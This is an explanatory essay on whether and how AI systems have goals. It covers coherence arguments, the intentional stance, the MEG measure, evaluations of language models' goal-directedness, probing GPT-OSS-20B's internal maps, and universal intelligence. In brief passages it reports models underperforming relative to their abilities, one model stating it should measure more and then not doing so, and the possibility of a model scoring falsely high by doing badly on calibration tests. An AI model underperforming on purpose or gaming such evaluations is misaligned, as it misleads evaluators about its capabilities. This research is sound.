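Economists had this argument decades earlier. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy rather than on the satisfaction they feel. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed a preference for tea. The theory, later known as *revealed preference*, requires her choices to be consistent, so she shouldn't buy coffee on another day when she could have afforded the tea.

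Samuelson's shopper can therefore fail only by contradicting herself, and whether she does depends on how finely the economist describes her options. If tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday count as different goods, she can buy tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday without contradiction. If the economist describes the options finely enough, no sequence of purchases is inconsistent. A utility function over whole histories describes options this finely, which is why the twitching robot counts as maximising one.

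In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected to how economists used the idea. If "she prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea, then a consistent person gets what she prefers whatever she does, and her preferences can't be used to judge her choices. Sen was particularly concerned about people who act from duty and choose what they believe is worse for themselves. By this definition, they preferred what they chose, so an economist who treats preference as welfare will conclude that they are better off.

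Revealed preference also treats mistakes as preferences, so a shopper who picks up decaffeinated coffee by accident counts as preferring it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes revealed preference as an often acceptable approximation that people can take too far, because failing at an achievable goal doesn't imply wanting to fail.

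### Whether simplicity can rule out the silly goals

One reply is that an observer could prefer simple goals, as scientists prefer simple theories. The utility function "1 for each step in A" takes a few words to write. The twitching robot's function has to specify the twitches, so if they follow no pattern, it is as long as the record of them.

Shah accepts much of this in a comment under Grace's essay on LessWrong. He agrees that the argument from coherence works if one starts by assuming that the agent cares about something and that what it cares about is probably simple. But he argues that the goal then comes from the assumption, not the theorem. Assuming simplicity alone doesn't rule out the constant utility function, since no function is simpler.

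Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty is greater when the agent makes mistakes. To explain a person's behaviour, an observer needs a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. The pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the observed policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. For any reward function, there is some planner that makes the pair fit.

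The bad Go player wants to win and misjudges corner fights, or so anyone watching would say. His moves fit these explanations just as well:

- He wants nothing and plays these moves from fixed habit. The reward is zero, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward.
- He wants to play exactly the moves he plays, and does so. The reward is 1 for each move that π makes and 0 for any other.
- He wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always does what he wants least.

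Preferring explanations with shorter descriptions doesn't rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits lets us calculate the player's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The silly explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. The sensible explanation has to add a great deal of detail about which of his moves are errors and how bad each one is. Explaining human biases takes similar detail. In one experiment, thinking of an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of their wants would have to quantify that difference.

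The sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the player wants to lose but chooses moves by a rule that works against his own wishes. This version fits his moves equally well and is only two minus signs longer, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether he wants to win or lose.

An observer who adopts the habit explanation or the exact-moves explanation will also conclude that the player did nothing wrong, even though he lost the game. Under both explanations, his *regret*, the difference between the best attainable return and the return he got, is zero.

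The result holds only for programming languages that express a few basic operations briefly. A program's length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation must be long. They support this by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and in one person at different times.

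Still, people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. Given such assumptions, it is again possible for the Go player to fail. But whether he fails depends on the assumptions as well as his moves, so an observer with different assumptions could read every move correctly and still reach a different verdict.

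### When the description is useful

Another reply is that a maximising description always exists but is only worth having if it makes prediction easier. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code by hand, but it is far quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Treating the twitching robot as a maximiser, however, adds work. A program that predicts the robot by modelling the world, calculating the consequences of each possible twitch and selecting the one with utility 1 will be longer than a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, and it will predict no better.

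The reply also explains the flaw in the function *U*. Nobody can write *U* down without already knowing what the robot will do, so it can't be used to predict the robot's behaviour. The claim "The program wants to win" does help us predict its moves, and the program's next move can prove the claim wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this standard to groups. A jazz ensemble or a school of fish counts as one agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Their example from machine learning is an *actor-critic* system, in which the critic tries to predict reward accurately and the actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly. Neither part maximises reward, but together they behave as if they did, so the goal belongs to the pair.

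Usefulness, however, depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may find that the best way to anticipate a laptop is to suppose that it wants things, while an engineer has a better model and no need for the wants. If having a goal means that a goal is the best available model, the laptop has one for its owner and lacks one for the engineer. Measuring usefulness by program length removes most of this variation, since switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount. But the fixed amount may be large, so the measure works best for comparing things that differ a great deal, such as a chess program and a twitching robot. (Researchers have developed formal measures of goal-directedness partly along these lines.)

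### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks Shah's argument is valid but that people conclude too much from it. It shows that any behaviour is possible for a maximiser, but predicting AI systems depends on which behaviour is likely. A fact can make twitching very improbable without ruling it out.

She also argues that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent. The twitching creature, which she calls Alex, might have real preferences that don't include this elaborate series of twitches. If so, and if Alex can notice the conflict and change, it has a reason to, however well an outsider's utility function fits its behaviour.

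Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that no longer includes the mornings. If the program prefers better memberships and also prefers to save money, but weighs these preferences differently at each step, then it has wasted money by its own standards. An outsider could instead say that the program wanted exactly this sequence, or that it enjoys talking to the gym's sales software.

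Pressure to change can come from the agent itself, from designers who select for success, or from competition with more coherent rivals. Grace expects agents that change to resemble their old selves with less internal conflict. For example, a creature that will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will usually look more goal-directed because it no longer works against itself.

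Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an entity will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference. Grace notes that humans still violate the axioms in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't affect odd preferences that are consistent. A creature can consistently value red balls more on Tuesdays, although an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball may be annoyed if the creature buys one for $15.

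In the comments, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguishes having goals *weakly*, when outcomes sometimes influence a decision, from having them *strongly*, when decisions maximise expected utility. Shah agrees that coherence arguments could explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, but he denies that intelligence alone guarantees even weak goals. In 2021 he gave the example of GPT-3, a language model of the time, which he thought it questionable to describe as caring about anything. Training may supply the missing step from intelligence to weak goals. If a trainer grades an agent on results, an agent that goes round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. That is a reason to expect agents that care about results, but it depends on how people train them.

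### What maximising is inside a real agent

Grace's reply depends on a creature having internal preferences that differ from its behaviour. She defends this idea by comparing two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily sitting and talking. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car move. The cars look the same from the street, but only the first couple are getting what they want, and the second car will probably drive off once the couple inside settle their argument.

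Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agrees that behaviour isn't enough but says that Grace hasn't explained what to look for inside the agent. In a footnote, she suggests that a preference would tend to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. That again describes behaviour, so the twitching robot might still count as maximising a utility function. Ngo questions the meaning, rather than the truth, of the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become maximisers. He says he doesn't know what it means for a real agent, and doubts that anyone else does.

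He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always better. Health points have something to do with real health, since people also die if they suffer enough damage, but no doctor can find such a number in a patient.

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Ngo, uses the same analogy to argue the opposite. He says that a proof that the best way to prioritise patients involves assigning them health points would be a great advance, even if the word "damage" were left undefined. Ngo accepts that this might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but says it would mislead someone building an artificial liver, because a liver has cells and metabolic pathways, not health points. He thinks a designer who wants to understand an agent's goals needs to know its concepts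 and desires and the role each plays in its thinking. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hopes to keep utility functions and restrict them with assumptions about how agents think. Ngo warns that early AI researchers spent decades trying to match internal concepts to mathematical formalisms and failed badly.

If someone is sitting in a parked car, a passer-by can ask them whether their outing is a success. Ngo complains that nobody has said what the equivalent would be for a machine.

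## Measuring whether a mouse or a language model pursues a goal

An observer who can't ask a machine what it wants can still try to predict what it will do by using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. The observer assumes that the machine is a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out what such an agent would do next, and checks whether the machine does it. As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarises the view, any object counts as an intentional system if assuming that it behaves rationally is a useful way to predict it. A computer can therefore qualify whether or not it really has beliefs or thoughts.

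Richard Sutton used this idea to complete the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which leaves open what it takes to have a goal. Sutton's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020) defines a goal-achieving system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Which is more useful can differ between people. Someone who lives with a thermostat understands it more usefully through its goal, while a repairer understands it more usefully through its switch. Matuschak writes in *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an earlier post by Sutton, that having a goal is in the relationship between observer and object, not in the object.

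The intentional stance is more useful for some objects than for others. *Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why that path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". The stance is clearly useful for the neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a Go program, because, as with the chess program, "it wants to win" is far shorter than any account of the mechanism.

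Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that talk of goals can add something to a mechanical account. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A description of its nerves and muscles is unlikely to show what these responses share that its other behaviour lacks, but the goal of getting food does. A simple thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a goal has little variety to unify.

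### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Its running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it makes one move. Its choice is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the choice well by assuming the mouse is optimising that function.

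Suppose the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To test the hypothesis, the observer needs to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave. The observer shouldn't expect perfection, because an incompetent mouse can want cheese too. So for each average utility a mouse could attain, the observer takes the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest *entropy*. That way, the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example, each of these policies is to go towards the cheese with some fixed probability *q*.

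The observer then finds the policy that best predicts the real mouse, and subtracts what a blind guess would have achieved:

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *m* is one of the maximally random policies, *d* is the mouse's decision, *s* is what it observed, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum is over all the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

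Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese three times in four. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, a model with probability *q* gets

0.75 × log₂ *q* + 0.25 × log₂(1 − *q*) + 1.

At *q* = 0.9 this comes to 0.06. At *q* = 1 it is minus infinity, because the mouse sometimes does what the model rules out. The best value is *q* = 0.75, which gives 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

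| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for the cheese, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese three times in four | 75% | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a perfect mouse gets 0.69 in their paper. Their own example, a mouse that is right 80% of the time, gets 0.19 on their scale and 0.28 in bits.)

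The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it is pursuing the cheese doesn't help predict its moves, so the mouse scores no better than one that chooses by tossing a coin.

In the last row, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese gets full marks because the method covers every attainable average utility, including the worst. MacDermott and colleagues defend this in a footnote, saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They also suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score whenever the mouse does worse than random, which is necessary for anyone who wants to judge success. Even with the sign, an observer can't distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants cheese and always gets the direction wrong, just as they couldn't tell from any record of moves whether the bad Go player wanted to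 lose.

### Why trivial goals score zero

A constant utility function makes every policy optimal, so any object could count as a maximiser of it. MEG gives this case a score of 0. If the mouse gets the same utility whatever it does, only one average utility is attainable, and the most random policy that attains it is a coin toss. The best prediction is then the same blind guess that MEG subtracts, which leaves 0. The score is also 0 when the utility depends only on outcomes the mouse can't affect. Doubling the utilities or adding 4 to each doesn't change the score, since the set of maximally random policies stays the same.

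The twitching robot needs a different remedy, because its made-up utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes, rather than being constant. Every deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions if the observer may use any utility function over them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict the utility function to variables other than the actions, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

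The restriction means the observer has to choose the variables, and a poor choice can hide a goal. If the mouse always goes left because it likes the warm corner there, an observer who records only cheese will give it a score of 0. MEG therefore measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Because MEG measures evidence, the score can also grow with the size of the task. A mouse that is right 75% of the time over 100 separate choices scores 18.9 bits, far more than a perfect mouse that chooses once.

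### Easy goals and narrow goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made the agent act at random more often, MEG fell towards zero, as it should.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG with respect to the true reward fell, even though the agent used in each version was optimal for it. As more policies do well at a task, doing well becomes weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The difference between definitional and substantive success is therefore partly a matter of degree, ranging from tasks where every policy succeeds, so that success is no evidence at all, to tasks where only one does, so that accidental success is very unlikely.

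In the same experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour. MEG with respect to this function stayed high. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so it behaves like an agent that wants only those squares. This narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the goal the designer had set, which rewarded the whole region.

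Means and ends can also be hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are connected with an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If a mouse can get cheese only by pressing a lever, it will appear at least as devoted to the lever as to the cheese. To find out whether pressing the lever is part of the mouse's goal, an observer has to change the situation, for example by disconnecting the lever and seeing whether the mouse keeps pressing once it has noticed.

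### The maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They first remove the cheese from the story of the mouse. No route is then better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

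The formula doesn't have this consequence, since it gives the mouse 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is correct, and it fits MacDermott and colleagues' warning about missing evidence. But it also means that MEG can't distinguish trying from not trying when success is impossible. A prospector who digs all summer in a valley without gold is trying to find gold, but measured by the gold he finds, his MEG is 0, the same as that of a man who sleeps all summer in a tent. To tell the two apart by MEG, an observer would have to watch them in a valley that has some gold.

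Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone. A stone has only one option, so a blind guess predicts its behaviour perfectly and the stone scores 0. They accept that the rule about outcomes beyond an agent's influence may already cover this case.

Then they bring back the mouse and replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. An observer could call the mouse perfect at reaching the black hole, but only by definition. MEG is 0 if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly point out that this result depends on how the observer formalises the situation. If the observer also records which side the mouse falls in from, a mouse that always falls in from the left could count as highly goal-directed.

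Their more serious objection is that an observer can describe the same goal in more or less detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece. It may want to eat now or store the cheese for later, and it may be after the protein or just want to stop being hungry. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be narrowed by adding another, as when winning a tennis match becomes winning it in under an hour. In CliffWorld, the optimal agent fitted the narrower goal better than the one its designer had written. New tests can rule out some descriptions. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese, it didn't want just any cheese, but every test leaves further descriptions that nobody has yet distinguished from one another.

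Rajcic and Søgaard add that real agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide what to do, the other mouse has to reason about its rival, which may be reasoning about it too. MEG as defined treats a single agent in surroundings that are otherwise random, and known methods for interacting agents become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

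They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Much of this already follows from Dennett's approach, which ties having a goal to successful prediction. The observer doesn't decide how well the model fits, though. Someone who wants the coin-tossing mouse to love cheese can choose to measure how strongly it pursues cheese, but the mouse will still score 0.

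### Whether relative means arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*. They define agency roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and take four conditions for it from earlier work: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in light of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. The four choices together make up the reference frame.

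Where an agent ends and its environment begins can depend on the activity. When a person uses a stick, for some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person. Whether something is the source of its action also depends on which causal variables the observer includes, and whether it adapts depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A policy that does different things in different states adapts if any change of output counts, but it is also a fixed rule, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

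Abel and colleagues' example for goals is a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. An observer can describe it as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and can describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these descriptions as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful ones. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, but they also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and leave that question for later research. If some principles are more defensible than others, the choice can be arbitrary only in the sense that the system doesn't determine it.

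Suppose the thermostat's owner sets the dial to 18 degrees on half the days and 20 on the others. In one frame, the goal is for the room to match the dial. A working thermostat scores 1 bit a day, while the broken one, which always keeps the room at 20, matches the dial half the time and scores 0, for the same reason as the mouse that always goes left. In another frame, the goal is for the room to be at 20 degrees, and only the broken thermostat succeeds every day. The owner has good reason to use the first frame because she bought the thermostat to follow the dial. Once she has chosen that frame, whether the thermostat passes is a matter of fact.

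*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes goals and beliefs as part of an optional perspective that an observer can take, not as inherent properties of the system. Dennett, by contrast, held that belief is perfectly objective, although an observer can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and confirm it only by how well that strategy works. The same could hold for goals, provided that the observer chooses the frame before seeing the result. Otherwise, the observer could choose a frame in which even the broken thermostat succeeds by definition.

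### What a language model could have done

All the scores so far mix up wanting and ability. A mouse with a blocked nose gets the cheese half the time and scores 0, however much it wants it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

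GD = (actual return − baseline return) / (attainable return − baseline return).

The baseline is the average return of a policy that acts at random. The attainable return is the highest average return that an agent with the same relevant abilities could get.

Suppose random behaviour gets 2 points, an agent's abilities would allow it to get 8, and it gets 5. Its goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. A perfect solver might get 10, but the calculation doesn't use that number. If the agent had got 8, its goal-directedness would have been 1. A more able agent that could have got 10 but got 8 would have a goal-directedness of only 0.75.

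Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, since it accounts for what the agent can do. But the most a stone can achieve is the baseline, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

To find out what a model could attain, Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test each part separately. They use a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block, but each reading is off by about a tenth of the block's height, and the instructions explain that repeated measurements give a better estimate. There are four main tasks:

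- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the model has to measure.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: build those two towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

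For the first task, the researchers run a separate test in which the model only has to estimate one block's height, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and sums their true heights. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the tower height the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it did in the separate test.

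The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even these two seemed to fall somewhat short on the information gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small to be certain. Far more capable models now exist, so these scores are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

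The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when it needed the heights to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, then built a suboptimal pair of towers without doing so. The researchers found that the greater length of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop in performance.

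How hard a model tried did not always match how well it did. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores because they carried out plans as well within the full task as they had in a separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly flawless in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower.

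The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with the encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

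The method depends on the separate tests bringing out the model's full ability. If the agent in the example above also makes a half-hearted effort in those tests, and the researchers therefore put its attainable return at 5, its score becomes (5 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, and argue that their results support this because the gap between the two would not otherwise have appeared. That supports the assumption on average, but an individual model could still get a misleadingly high score by doing badly throughout.

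The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Companies often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals very well. A score of 0.5 therefore shows that the model didn't use its full ability on the task it was given, but not whether it used the rest on something else.

### Reading the map inside the model

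A model can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Someone who walks to a shop that moved last month goes to the wrong place, but still wants to shop just as much. To judge their behaviour, we need to know where they believe the shop is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the equivalent of that belief inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI.

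The researchers gave the model a text map of a square grid with walls, an agent and a goal, and asked it to move the agent to the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like. Since the whole map was visible, they could calculate the best moves and compare them with the model's.

The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards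 it. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games.

The researchers trained *probes* to find out how the model represented the grid. Probes are small programs that guess what is in each square from the numbers active inside the model. The best kind of probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It was poor at identifying walls, but its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids. Together, the probe's guesses form a blurred map, which the researchers treat as the model's belief about where things are.

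They then compared each of the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% on the most maze-like grids to 88.4% on nearly open ones. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone can't support that inference, because it doesn't show whether the model took a wrong turn towards a misplaced goal or for no reason.

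The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. With only four possible moves, and often more than one optimal, some moves that are wrong on the real grid would be right on the decoded map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. Averaged across grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Some of that improvement comes from the looser test, because a move that is wrong for one goal position is more likely to be right for at least one of ten.

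The researchers could also partly recover the model's plans. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from the model's internal state just after it finished reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from its state before reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess. The decoder predicted longer sequences better from the earlier state, getting the next five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses.

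A probe may be able to read a map from the model's internal state even if the model doesn't use the map. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they made the replacement in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the decoded maps cause the moves. They also didn't probe for a preference. Their probes could locate the square that the prompt had told the model to reach, but couldn't show how much that instruction influenced the model's route and how much a useless key did.

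## A universal intelligence test whose winner depends on its weights

McCarthy tied intelligence to achieving goals in the world, and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Tasks such as finding cheese or stacking blocks each measure that degree for only one goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single scale for all goals and all kinds of agent. They summarised the definitions they had collected from other researchers by saying that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

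An agent measured on this scale may not understand language, so the examiner can't tell it the goal. In Legg and Hutter's test, each environment instead sends the agent rewards, much as a trainer gives a dog treats, and the agent has to find out what earns them. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another might reward solving a puzzle. The test relies on something like the reward hypothesis, since it leaves out any goal that reward can't express.

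### Adding up every environment

The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that policy π earns in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

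Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

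An intelligent choice can still fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says "Yes" and pockets it if the player says "No". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time, but on that round the man shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. The score accounts for such bad luck by averaging over all environments.

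Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. An environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the ranking. The test measures only an agent's results, not how it gets them, so Legg and Hutter would accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough.

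### Left and right

A test with only two environments shows how the weights affect the result. Each environment lasts ten rounds, and in each round the agent chooses left or right. The first environment gives a reward of 0.1 for every "left" and the second gives 0.1 for every "right", so the maximum total reward in either is 1.

| Policy | Earns where left pays | Earns where right pays | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
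|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Toss a coin each round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start left, switch if it doesn't pay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Swapping the weights reverses the order of the first two policies. The learner in the last row loses only 0.08 because it discovers its mistake in one round. Legg and Hutter similarly expected the weights in the full test to matter less for highly intelligent machines.

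But suppose the first choice is final, so that an agent that starts on the wrong side earns nothing in any round. Learning from a mistake no longer helps, because the agent cannot recover from it, so the learner scores 0.9 with the first pair of weights and 0.1 with the second, exactly like "always left".

In the full test, the weights depend on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. It must be a *universal Turing machine*, one that can run any program, but there are infinitely many to choose from. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments built on logical rules. An environment whose program is three bits shorter than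 another's has eight times the weight.

Changing the machine alters these lengths by at most the size of an interpreter that lets one machine imitate another. This guarantee works well for predicting a sequence, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. It is much weaker for the weights, because a 20-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank.

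### How a prior becomes dogmatic

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the change could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The paper is mainly about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with a *prior* that gives each environment a probability proportional to its weight. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

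AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, because it maximises the weighted average that the test reports, but only if the agent and the test use the same machine.

To make AIXI misbehave, Leike and Hutter choose a policy that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment around it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward is 0 for ever, which they call hell. They give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small positive ε. Every environment still has some weight, so the prior counts as universal.

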